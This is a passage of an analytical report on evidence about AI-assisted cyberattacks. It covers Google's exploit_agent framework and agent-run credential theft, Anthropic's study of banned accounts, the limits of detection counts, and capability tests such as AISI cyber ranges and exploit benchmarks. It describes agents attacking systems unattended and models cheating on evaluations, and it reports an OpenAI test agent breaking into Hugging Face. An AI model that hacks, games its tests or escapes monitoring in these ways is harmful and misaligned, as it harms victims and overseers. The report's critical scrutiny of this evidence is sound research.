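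Google has high confidence that AI helped the criminals both find the flaw and write the exploit, but the published evidence is stronger for the writing. The script could have looked the same if a person had found the flaw and then asked a model to write the exploit. People were finding contradictions in login code long before language models existed. The Next Web's statement that the model "surfaced" the error therefore goes beyond the published evidence.

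John Hultquist, chief analyst at GTIG, wrote that if criminals were doing this, well-resourced state hackers "probably are too", according to The Signal's *Google* (2026). That was a reasonable guess, but not a finding about any state. Anthropic's later report on GTG-10007, whose agents found zero-days in a security product, supports his guess only if that group worked for a government.

### The six-hour credential theft

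Google's next report, published on 8 September 2026, describes an operation that agents largely ran. In the second quarter of the year, a hacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used them to steal thousands of credentials belonging to third parties. The hacker gave an AI coding chatbot a prompt and a set of written instructions for agents. The resulting agents scanned for weaknesses, collected credentials, fixed errors and changed network addresses without continuous human input, according to CyberInsider. The traffic was harder to tell from legitimate activity because it came from the first victim's systems.

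The hacker planned, built and ran the campaign in under six hours, which probably doesn't include the time needed to break into the cloud. ITPro's opening sentence includes the break-in in the six hours and credits it to AI agents, but its fuller description starts the six hours at the planning stage. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) also reports that the hacker "first broke into" the cloud and then assembled the agents.

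None of these accounts estimates how long the campaign would have taken without AI. Conventional software can scan thousands of systems quickly, so the agents probably saved the most time in setting up the scans and handling problems. That fits Google's view, as reported by CyberInsider, that the techniques were old but the speed and independence were new.

The operation was probably criminal. SiliconANGLE reports that Mandiant traced it to a "suspected financially motivated actor". SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* names TeamPCP, a group known for planting malware in open-source software, but the other accounts don't name anyone. SecurityWeek may have included a detail the others left out, or combined two cases from the same report.

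Google separately found an exposed server running Recon, a reconnaissance platform for agents that could sort and check more than 23,800 stolen secrets, such as credentials for cloud and AI services. CyberInsider mentions no suspect. The number of secrets is a poor measure of the number of victims, since one company can lose hundreds and some secrets may no longer work.

Chinese espionage groups were trying to build similar systems. CyberInsider describes a China-linked group that tried to build an agent to study a target and decide how to explore it, but did not finish the agent. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a China-nexus group "built" an automated system for breaking in and for the work that follows, while SecurityWeek describes a group that was experimenting with tools for that purpose. These could be different groups, or one group whose progress the journalists understood differently.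 None of the three accounts mentions a victim.

### The exploit_agent attack

On 16 November 2026, Google reported what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from end to end (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The evidence came from an exposed server that the hackers had used to prepare attacks. The server held data stolen from victims and a framework called exploit_agent, which connected several agents to commercial and locally run models.

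Software makers fix security flaws by releasing updates, or patches. Anyone who compares the new code with the old can see what changed and often work out what the flaw was. Hackers have long used this method to attack organisations that are slow to install updates. exploit_agent automated this method for popular web applications. It compared the versions, looked for the flaw, drafted an exploit and ran it, without a person approving each step.

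#### Whether it worked

Kelli Vanderlee, a senior GTIG analyst who co-wrote the report, said the framework automated the process through to exploiting a flaw "to gain unauthorised access to organisations" (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, Information Age, 2026). This implies that some of the attacks succeeded. In the same article, Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, more cautiously described a system set up to reach "an attempted break-in". *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) notes that Google did not disclose how many organisations the framework had successfully attacked.

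The hackers may not have used exploit_agent to steal the data. The server also held scripts for guessing passwords and installing web shells, small programs that let an outsider control a web server, and the hackers could have used those instead. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a comment in one file described exploit_agent as a "pilot", so the hackers may still have been testing it.

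An unattended system could also fail often, though that might not matter much to a hacker who can try the next website with little effort. On 21 October, developers fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, and hundreds of purported exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. Google does not link these exploits to exploit_agent, but writing them was a similar task.

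#### Who was behind it

Google did not name a group or a state. The description "Russian-speaking" is based on comments in the code. Information Age reports that a Russian speaker may have developed the framework, operated it, or done both. Data on the server suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites.

Russian intelligence might well want access to French media, but the other targets suit criminals at least as well. One script removed other hackers' web shells, which would help somebody competing for control of poorly protected websites. Matthews and Information Age both describe the hackers as criminals. That seems more likely than a state operation, but the evidence in these accounts does not establish a motive.

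Other hackers have used frameworks that security testers wrote and released for free. According to Markovic, the FBI warned on 13 November that hackers had used one of these, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in sectors including government, defence and healthcare. Suspected China-linked espionage groups were among those trying out such tools, and one group was building its own framework, probably for spying.

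Google says the frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. The risk of detection is probably a bigger problem for a spy who wants to read a ministry's email for months than for a criminal who needs access for only an afternoon. This may be one reason the clearest examples of unattended attacks are not state cases. Google expects the tools to become stealthier.

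### Which attack was the first autonomous one

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that GTG-1002 was the first documented large-scale attack with so little human involvement. Google was counting fully autonomous attacks, a different category. According to some news coverage, it had still not seen one as of September 2026, and it announced the first that November.

Anthropic measured how much of the work Claude did under human supervision. Google's November claim concerns whether a person had to step in between the release of a patch and the attack. GTG-1002 would not meet Google's standard, because an operator approved the use of exploits.

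GTG-1002's agents did a wider range of work than exploit_agent, however, much of it inside victims' networks. The published evidence of exploit_agent working independently extends only as far as the break-in. The server also contained scripts for exploring a victim's network, but the accounts of the case do not describe agents running them unattended. "End to end" therefore seems to mean the whole process of finding and exploiting a flaw, which is only part of the attack lifecycle.

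| Statement | What it covers | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025: first large-scale attack with so little human involvement | Most of the attack lifecycle, from reconnaissance to data theft | Built the framework, chose targets, approved exploits and the final theft |
| Google, September 2026: no such attack seen (in CyberInsider's wording) | Finding a zero-day and exploiting it against a real target | Nothing once the process had started, if such a case existed |
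| Google, November 2026: first attack without a human in the loop | From a released patch to the use of an exploit | Set up the framework; presumably chose what it should attack |

Journalists also reported Google's September statement in two ways. According to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* (2026), Google had not seen a fully autonomous, end-to-end attack of any kind. CyberInsider reported more narrowly that Google had not seen hackers use an end-to-end autonomous process to find and exploit zero-days against real targets. The narrower version is probably closer to what Google wrote, because a journalist is more likely to drop a qualification about zero-days than to add one.

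If so, the September statement was still true in November, because exploit_agent looked for flaws that the software's maker had already found and fixed, which are not zero-days. If eSecurity Planet's version is right, the simplest explanation is that Google identified exploit_agent after finishing its September report, which would not be a contradiction either.

Neither the exploit_agent case nor the GTG-10007 case combines the discovery of a zero-day with its unattended use against a victim. Google describes exploit_agent as automating "vulnerability discovery", but its agents had a patch to show them where to look, and finding a flaw without that help is usually much harder. GTG-10007's agents did find unknown flaws, but Anthropic did not describe them attacking real targets unattended.

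Google also counted 22 zero-days that hackers exploited in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month in 2025, according to Otto. AI may have contributed to the increase, but the count does not separate flaws that AI helped to find from the rest.

Each "first" also covers only what the company has seen. Vanderlee called exploit_agent the first example "that we identified", a qualification that some headlines left out. In an earlier campaign, in August 2026, hackers attacked hundreds of organisations through PaperCut, a print-management product, and used language models to test known flaws and compile lists of targets. That campaign might also qualify, but Information Age does not report how closely people directed it.

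Otto also mentions that in the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, apparently without aiming at specific targets. Depending on how it happened, this may have been an earlier break-in without a human in the loop. It would not disprove Google's claim, which concerns threat actors who deliberately set AI to attack somebody.

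## What counts of banned accounts show

Counts of cases have the same limits as these "firsts". The most detailed count comes from Anthropic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It is good evidence of what hackers ask Claude to do, but it does not show how many of them work for governments. Other published totals count different things, and none shows how common state misuse is.

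### How Anthropic chose and classified the accounts

Anthropic found the 832 accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. They are some of the accounts it investigated and banned in that period. Guru and colleagues chose those with enough detail to classify and do not say how many they left out.

The researchers summarised what each account had done, then matched the methods in each summary to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, which groups specific techniques under broader tactics such as gaining access or stealing data. The 832 accounts produced 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques across all 14 tactics.

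Choosing accounts with plenty of detail probably affected the results, because somebody who runs an agent for a week leaves much more to classify than somebody who makes one request and gets a refusal. About 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, but the share among all hackers using Claude may be lower.

The study does not separate state-linked accounts from the rest. Guru and colleagues anonymised the data and discuss only one group individually, GTG-1002, which ran the 2025 espionage campaign. The other accounts could belong to criminals, hacktivists, amateurs or intelligence officers, so the study's percentages do not describe state hackers in particular.

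### What the users wanted

Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks, and few used it to move around inside a victim's network.

| Use of Claude | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any method | 84.4% |
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Moving between machines in a network | 6.5% |

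These figures describe the help that users sought, so they are not a count of attacks.

The typical account used Claude for 16 techniques. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter summary of the study, reports that the least skilled users averaged about 16 and the most skilled about 20. Guru and colleagues write that five years ago, 16 techniques might have indicated a well-resourced operation. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, but so did some accounts Anthropic considered low-risk.

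### How Anthropic scored risk

Anthropic scored each account from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points were for the threat the user posed, based on factors such as intent, skill and efforts to hide. Up to 35 were for how much the model could contribute to the harm, with extra weight for tools that can automate actions. Up to 30 were for actual or potential consequences.

Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, but Guru and colleagues added them. Suppose a malware author gets 30 points for threat, 25 for the model's contribution and none for consequences because nobody has found a victim. Adding these gives 55, while multiplying them gives zero. Anthropic wanted to notice such a person before any attack. The drawback is that although a high score indicates a concerning case, it doesn't measure how likely an attack was to succeed or how much damage it did.

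The 54 accounts that used Claude to move through networks had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all the accounts. Technical skill was only weakly correlated with the other parts of the score (0.28). That fits Anthropic's view that skill is a poor guide to risk, but Claude graded the users' skill from their prompts and tool use, and inaccurate grades would make the correlation look weaker than it is.

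Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from about 33% to 56%. Use of Claude to find user accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, and its use for automated data theft rose by 6.2%. Help with phishing fell by 8.6%, and help with developing tools fell by 12%.

The rise in risk was mostly from low to medium. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (jcmunera, 2026), a security practitioner's blog post, reports that fewer than 1% of the 793 users in an earlier version of the data, or at most seven people or groups, had a high or critical score.

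### What Verizon published

The earlier version was an analysis of 11 months of data that Anthropic gave to Verizon, an American telecommunications company that publishes a large annual study of security breaches. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) gives a median of 15 techniques per user, though some used 40 or 50.

Verizon also checked how unusual the AI-assisted malware was. The median technique already appeared in 55 known malicious programs, and less than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Verizon concluded that AI was mainly "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect", according to CGTN (2026), but added that rapid progress in AI might already have made this conclusion outdated.

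This supports the early view that AI helped hackers do familiar things faster, and it draws on far more users than the published case studies do. But ATT&CK is a catalogue of known methods, so it is poorly suited to finding new ones. Guru and colleagues matched every observation to an existing category, but they say ATT&CK has no category for an agent that links the stages of an attack and decides what to do next. They consider that ability the main reason GTG-1002 was so dangerous.

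Verizon records motives for the breaches in its main dataset. Espionage, for example, was a motive in 21% of breaches in education and 3% in finance. But Verizon's summary does not break down the Claude users by motive.

### Accounts, networks and groups

Anthropic also publishes the number of accounts it bans for any reason. It banned 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 in the first half of 2025, 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026), and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026.

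That last increase is almost eightfold, but it is very weak evidence about hackers because the total covers every kind of violation, including using Claude from a country where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic's enforcement may also have changed. The number of bans it reversed equaled about 3% of the number of appeals in the second half of 2025 and about 11% in the next half-year, which could mean that it was banning more people by mistake.

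OpenAI counts operations and networks. *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) gives a total of more than 20 since the start of that year. A later total of over 40, for February 2024 to October 2025, covers networks that OpenAI had "disrupted and reported", so it leaves out any that OpenAI stopped but did not report.

OpenAI's choice of cases also varies. Its October 2025 report has three case studies labelled as cyber operations, while its February 2026 report has none. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two propaganda campaigns. Neither 2026 report updates the running total. These gaps don't show that hackers had stopped using ChatGPT, since OpenAI may have chosen to write about other things.

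Google came closest to counting state hackers when it reported on Gemini use during 2024, because it counted groups it had already linked to particular governments. It could not count state groups it had not identified.

| Published total | What it counts | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Guru and colleagues: 832 | Banned accounts, also called "actors" | Hacking cases with enough detail to classify |
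| Anthropic: 11.4 million in six months | Banned accounts | All policy violations |
| OpenAI: over 40 | Networks that it disrupted and reported | Hacking, scams, propaganda and surveillance |
| Google: more than 40 | Hacking groups it already tracked | Groups backed by China, Iran, North Korea or Russia |

These units cannot be converted into one another. The developer of the ScopeCreep malware opened a new ChatGPT account for each conversation, so one person accounted for several bans. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes one account whose user edited status reports about a propaganda effort with at least hundreds of staff. When hackers use stolen API keys, the account may belong to an innocent customer.

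Even the 832 may not all be separate accounts. Guru and colleagues treat GTG-1002 as one actor with one score, although Anthropic banned several accounts in that case. Security Point Break (2026) describes the 793 in Verizon's version as "malicious actors", which readers could take to mean 793 different people or groups. If some of them had several accounts, the number of people or groups is lower.

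Adding the companies' totals would also count some hackers and propagandists twice. OpenAI linked a propaganda operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 to an actor whose accounts OpenAI had banned the year before.

### Why the totals do not give a rate

To work out what share of Claude's users are state hackers, one would need the number of state-linked users and the total number of users. Finding the share of state hacking operations that use AI would instead require knowing how many operations there are, but governments keep most of them secret and victims never discover some of them.

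The number of known cases also depends on what share of operations a developer detects. Suppose state hackers run 100 operations on a developer's platform in one year, and the developer detects 20% of them. The next year they run 200, but they hide better and the developer detects only 10%. The developer finds 20 operations in each year, even though the total doubled.

| | Operations | Share detected | Known cases |
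|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Year 2 | 200 | 10% | 20 |

These numbers are invented, but they show how misuse could double without any change in the published count. If there were 200 operations again in the third year and detection recovered to 20%, the count would double to 40 with no increase in misuse.

Published case studies are also a selection of notable cases, and Martin points out that Anthropic's September 2026 report gives no broader figures for the scale of misuse. State operations may be especially likely to appear in case studies because they are newsworthy. But they may also be harder to detect than ordinary crime, because state hackers can put more effort into hiding. It is therefore unclear whether the published cases make state misuse look more or less common than it is.

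#### Whether the rise in risk was real

Better detection can change percentages as well as totals. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 medium-risk hackers behave the same way all year. In the first half, a developer catches 200 of the low-risk hackers and 100 of the medium-risk ones, so medium-risk hackers make up 33% of those caught. In the second half, it again catches 200 low-risk hackers, but improved monitoring catches 250 medium-risk ones. Their share rises to 56%, matching the change in Anthropic's study.

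Guru and colleagues acknowledge that improved detection may have contributed to the rise. Better detection could also have raised individual scores, because an investigator who finds more evidence of intent or consequences has reason to give more points for the same behaviour.

Some of the rise was probably real. Google and Anthropic both described hackers giving more of their work to agents during 2026, and Google's evidence includes attacks that used other companies' models. But the 1.7-fold increase in Anthropic's data does not measure how much riskier hackers became.

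The study has even less evidence for its statement that the number of hackers using AI is growing, because it bases this on the rising share of riskier accounts. If the 832 accounts include all 793 in Verizon's version, the extra month added only 39, compared with an average of 72 a month over the previous 11. That doesn't show a decline either, since Anthropic may not have finished investigating the most recent cases.

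### Figures that would separate growth from better detection

The most basic improvement would be for developers to count state-linked operators separately, merging each operator's accounts and giving a confidence level for each attribution. They could publish these counts every six months, alongside the number of active users. They could also give the date each operation began, because clearing a backlog of old cases can look like a surge in new ones.

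A developer could check whether misuse had grown by running its current detection system on records from the earlier and later periods. This would remove the effect of improved detection, provided the company had kept comparable records. It would not reveal operations that the current system misses.

A developer could estimate how many state hacking operations it misses by having testers carry out simulated ones without telling the monitoring team. If the team detected 20% of the tests one year and 10% the next, but found 20 real cases in both years, that would suggest that misuse had doubled. The accuracy of the estimate would depend on how closely the tests resembled what state hackers do.

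Comparing two sources of detection could also help estimate the total number of operations. Suppose automated monitoring finds 20 operations and outside tips reveal 15, five of which the monitoring also found. The monitoring caught a third of the operations revealed by tips. If it catches a third of all operations, there are about 60 in total. This estimate would probably be too low, because careless hackers are easier for both monitoring and outsiders to find.

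Reviewing a random sample of users would avoid that problem, but the sample would have to be very large. If one user in 100,000 were a state hacker, a review of 10,000 users would most likely find none. A developer could instead sample accounts with weak signs of hacking at a higher rate than other accounts, then weight the results to estimate the total.

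## What controlled tests of hacking ability show

To measure how much of a state hacker's work an AI model can do by itself, researchers give it a target they control and see whether it gets in. Even a complete count of the state hackers who use AI would not show this. Researchers can also repeat the attempt, swap in another model and read everything each model does. The results make several of the developers' field reports more believable, but they show very little about how much AI helps a skilled state team.

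### Isolated puzzles

The simplest test is a capture-the-flag challenge, a puzzle from hacking competitions. The tester hides a piece of text (the flag) in a system with a security flaw, and the model has to exploit the flaw to read it. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, has a large set of these puzzles. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April 2026, solved the expert-level ones 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Before April 2025, no model could solve any at that level.

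AISI also rates self-contained tasks by how long a human expert would need, then estimates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts that length at 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview then completed all six of the longest tasks, each rated at eight hours or more, on every attempt, so the tasks were too easy to show its limit.

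A hacking puzzle tests a narrow skill, and the solver knows a solution exists, whereas an intruder in a ministry's network has to combine many steps without knowing whether any route leads to the data.

### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines. In AISI's range The Last Ones, a complete attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of a company's whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Another range, Cooling Tower, includes the kind of systems that control industrial equipment. AISI gave its hardest range, Zero Energy, stronger security controls and did not build in an attack route for the model to find (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

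| Range | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | Never finished; 16 of 32 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | Finished 3 of 10 attempts; 22 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | Finished 6 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |
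| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | Never finished |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Finished every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Finished all 12 runs |

Each version of Mythos Preview made only ten attempts at The Last Ones, so the difference between their results could easily be chance. The Zero Energy result is clearer, because GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which would be unlikely if its true success rate on that network were below about 78%. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

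The ranges are still easier than many real targets. In The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, the model starts with access to the network and is not penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had no security team watching either, and Thesis9 reports that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, which a hacker using the public version would have to get around.

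The Zero Energy result is therefore strong evidence that a model can break into a carefully designed network that nobody is guarding. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience. Because the range had no defenders, the test does not show whether the model could stay hidden in a ministry's network for months.

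### Searches for flaws in real software

Testers can also give a model real software and ask it to find a flaw nobody knows about. The model cannot have memorised such a flaw during training, as it might the solution to an old puzzle. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this. Anthropic put the program and its source code in an isolated environment and let Mythos Preview read the code, run it and test suspected flaws. Another instance of the model then filtered out trivial findings, and human experts checked the most serious ones.

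The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The successful run cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The total for all thousand runs, just under $20,000, is a fairer measure of the cost, although those runs also produced several dozen other findings.

Finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it are separate skills. Anthropic tested exploit writing on Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already fixed. Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. By September, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The test leaves out the browser's process sandbox, which a real attacker would also have to get past to reach the rest of the computer from a compromised web page.

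In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI checked Anthropic's claims against the public evidence. The group combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

They were less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In May 2026, 21 organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free usage for such searches, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

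Anthropic's later results fit this distinction. In a test on open-source software, Mythos 5.1 caused at least a crash in 78.7% of trials, about the same as the less capable Opus 5 (79.4%). But it took full control of a program's execution on 17 targets, compared with four for Opus 5.

GPT-6 Astra improved at both skills. The security company Irregular gave the model 226 challenges on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. The model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. It solved none in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

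OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports stronger results from expert-led assessments. The model broke out of a hardened browser and, separately, gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI therefore gave it a "Critical" rating for hacking, which no earlier model had received. The rating requires a model to work without human intervention, but OpenAI does not say how much the experts guided it. The experts may also have chosen different targets from Irregular's, or used "hardened" more loosely.

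Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two risk tiers, which covers models that still cannot complete large operations without people. The two companies define their ratings differently, so the ratings do not show which model is better at hacking.

#### Cheating and real break-ins

A model can also score points in ways the testers did not intend. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview captured 226 flags in a benchmark called ExploitGym, but only 157 by exploiting the flaw that the testers had specified. Using another flaw makes the test a worse measure of a particular skill, though it would make no difference to a victim which flaw an attacker used.

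ExploitGym also led to a real break-in when OpenAI agents taking the test hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. This is unusually direct evidence that a model's abilities can carry over from a test to a working company's systems, but it doesn't show how often an attack on a chosen target would succeed.

### People with and without AI

None of these tests measures how much using a model helps a person. RAND, a policy research organisation, studied this for AISI in a randomised trial, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave half of 157 lower-skilled participants access to AI tools from 2025. All the participants attempted three attack chains, each covering an attack from first step to last.

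On the easiest chain, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by five among people with a technical background. The overall results and the time savings were generally not statistically significant, but a trial of this size can miss a fairly large benefit. For example, in a trial with 40 novices in each group, about 30% of whom finished, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly 20 points. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. The AI also refused some requests from half of the people using it, which slowed them down.

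Months later, in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code with two models from early 2026. The agents solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave instructions that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge and intervened only when a process got stuck. In one case, an agent saved time by building on what a different model had already done to the target.

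This second study had no human comparison group, but together with the trial it is good evidence about novices. Most people could not complete the harder challenges, and an agent that almost anyone could install later completed them. The same reasoning does not apply to an intelligence service, because its staff could probably have solved the challenges unaided.

### How the tests fit the reported operations

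The tests support Anthropic's description of the GTG-1002 campaign. Even Sonnet 4.5, released just after Anthropic had stopped the campaign, was reliable only on tasks that take an expert about 15 minutes. A group using Claude at the time would have needed to split attacks into small tasks and check the answers. GTG-1002 did both, partly because Claude reported false findings.

GTG-20006's intrusions are plausible for a similar reason. Opus 4.6 got halfway through The Last Ones on average by itself. A skilled operator directing it inside a victim's network, as Anthropic says happened in these intrusions, could supply what it lacked.

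GTG-10007's zero-days are harder to judge because Anthropic does not say which versions of its models found them. Opus 4.6 could rarely write a Firefox exploit, but Opus 5 succeeded in 131 of 250 attempts. The confirmed flaws are still believable because the security products and appliances the group studied may have been easier targets than a browser, and its agents could retry failed attempts.

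Of these tests, the ExploitBench benchmark most closely matches what the hackers did. Its task is almost the same as that of exploit_agent, the framework that turned software updates into attacks. The model gets a flawed version of Chrome's JavaScript engine and the patch that fixes it. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine's process for 21 of 41 flaws. The hackers attacked web applications, which are often much easier to exploit, so they may not have needed a model that good.

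Hackers can run open-weight models without a developer monitoring them. AISI found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tests as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. A group that hosts its own model, as UNC6508 did, might therefore be using one that is only months behind the best public models. AISI cautioned against using this gap to predict whether open-weight models will match Mythos Preview's more recent jump in performance.

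The tests are least informative about avoiding detection, even though most of the banned accounts in Anthropic's study had sought help with it. Irregular tested this skill separately, and GPT-6 Astra scored 52% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, so the newer model's large gains elsewhere did not extend to it. These scores do not show whether GTG-20006's automated rebuilding of its malware worked well.

#### What the operator adds

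A test score can overstate or understate what a hacker would achieve with the same model. Most of these tests run the model without the safeguards that are on in the public product. A hacker may also have to find a way into the network, which AISI's older ranges provide at the start.

On the other hand, a well-funded group can build better tools and pay for longer attempts than the testers allow. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the spending limit on The Last Ones. In the ExploitBench results that Cheng and colleagues published in May 2026, only one model other than Mythos Preview gained full control. It did so for two of the 41 flaws, and only with proprietary software built around it. GTG-1002's framework could have made a similar difference, so a test of Claude alone would not measure what that group could do.

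### Capability, use and uplift

Reports on AI hacking often merge three claims that need different evidence. The first is that a model can do a task, the second is that a state actor used it for that task, and the third, called uplift, is that the actor did better than it could have without the model. For example, the North Korean group APT45 used Gemini to check known flaws and exploits, but that use alone doesn't establish uplift.

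| Claim | Evidence needed | Evidence about APT45 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: a model can do the task | Tests on puzzles, networks or real software | Agents can exploit many known flaws in tests |
| Use: a state actor used a model for it | Account records, malware or a breached network, plus attribution | Google saw thousands of prompts from the group |
| Uplift: the actor did better than it could have without AI | A comparison of similar people with and without AI | Google judged the work "impractical" without AI, but published no comparison |

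Google's judgement may well be right, since checking thousands of flaws by hand would take many people. But how much the group gained depends on how many of those exploits it needed and what its own staff or conventional software could have produced.

The nearest thing to a comparison of skilled teams comes from a three-day competition run by Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams gained most and less-skilled ones did worse, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). The organisers did not assign agents at random, so the experienced teams that used them may have been stronger to begin with. The contestants were also solving puzzles, with no defenders to avoid.

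No randomised trial of professional intrusion teams, state or otherwise, appears to have been published. Such a trial would need to measure more than whether the teams got in. A team that already breaks into 95% of its targets can improve its success rate by at most five percentage points, but AI might let it attack five times as many targets or work with half the staff. The team might also be caught more often, which only a trial with active defenders would show.

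## How outsiders can check a developer's report

Tests can make a developer's report more believable, but only evidence from the operation itself can show that the reported events took place. A typical report makes four claims: that the operation happened, that AI did the stated part of it, that the named state was behind it, and that the stated harm followed. Different parties hold the evidence for each claim, and confirming one may not help confirm the others. For example, a ministry might find an intruder in its network where a developer told it to look, but still not know whether a person or an AI agent had entered the commands.

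### What would confirm each claim

Victims, email providers and hosting companies may all hold traces of an intrusion. Any of them can show, without relying on the AI developer, that an operation happened.

AI's part in the work is much harder to confirm from outside. The best evidence is the record of prompts, replies and tool results, which usually only the developer has. But Google found exploit_agent on the hackers' own server, and the PROMPTSTEAL program contained the prompts it sent to the model. Victims' logs can also help a little. Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work, so if anyone tried them, GTG-1002's victims should have records of the failed logins. Unusually fast activity would be consistent with an AI agent, but also with an ordinary script.

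Governments hold most of the evidence of a state's role, because their intelligence agencies sometimes obtain another state's orders or payment records. Security companies can often link an operation to a group they have followed for years, but they usually depend on governments, leaks or court cases to connect that group to an employer.

Victims are best placed to find out what the hackers took, if they kept good enough logs. In many countries they must report thefts of personal data to a regulator. The consequences of a theft are harder to trace. A drone company could confirm that it had lost its designs, but only the people who received them would know whether the designs were useful.

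### Published indicators

Indicators of compromise are the easiest check, because thousands of organisations can use them at once. A security team searches its own records for the addresses and files listed in the report. If one of its computers contacted an attacker's server in the month reported, the team has evidence that the operation was real and reached its network. Other firms keep records of past server activity and could also notice a mistake in the published indicators.

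A search that finds nothing is much less informative than one that finds a match. GTG-1002 had roughly 30 targets, so almost every organisation that looked for it would find nothing even if Anthropic's whole account were true. Matches can also mislead, because hosting companies rent the same IP address to one customer after another. An IP address or a file also seldom shows whether AI did the work.

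Companies differ in how much they publish. For GTG-1002, Anthropic gave indicators only to selected partners. In September 2026 it published them for GTG-20006 and several criminal groups, but its account of GTG-10007 has none. Martin considers OpenAI's similar publications less detailed than the September report, and they lack indicators that security teams can use. For example, OpenAI withheld the email address that connected a ChatGPT account to UTA0388's phishing.

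The kind of misuse explains part of the difference. An agent that breaks into networks leaves addresses and files behind, whereas someone who asks a chatbot to polish an email may leave nothing a security team could search for. That excuse does not apply to the UTA0388 address, which another investigator had reportedly already published.

Malware is easier to share. Samples of HONESTCUE, which prompted Gemini to generate code, were on VirusTotal, where other analysts could use them to check Google's description.

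### The hotel Wi-Fi campaign

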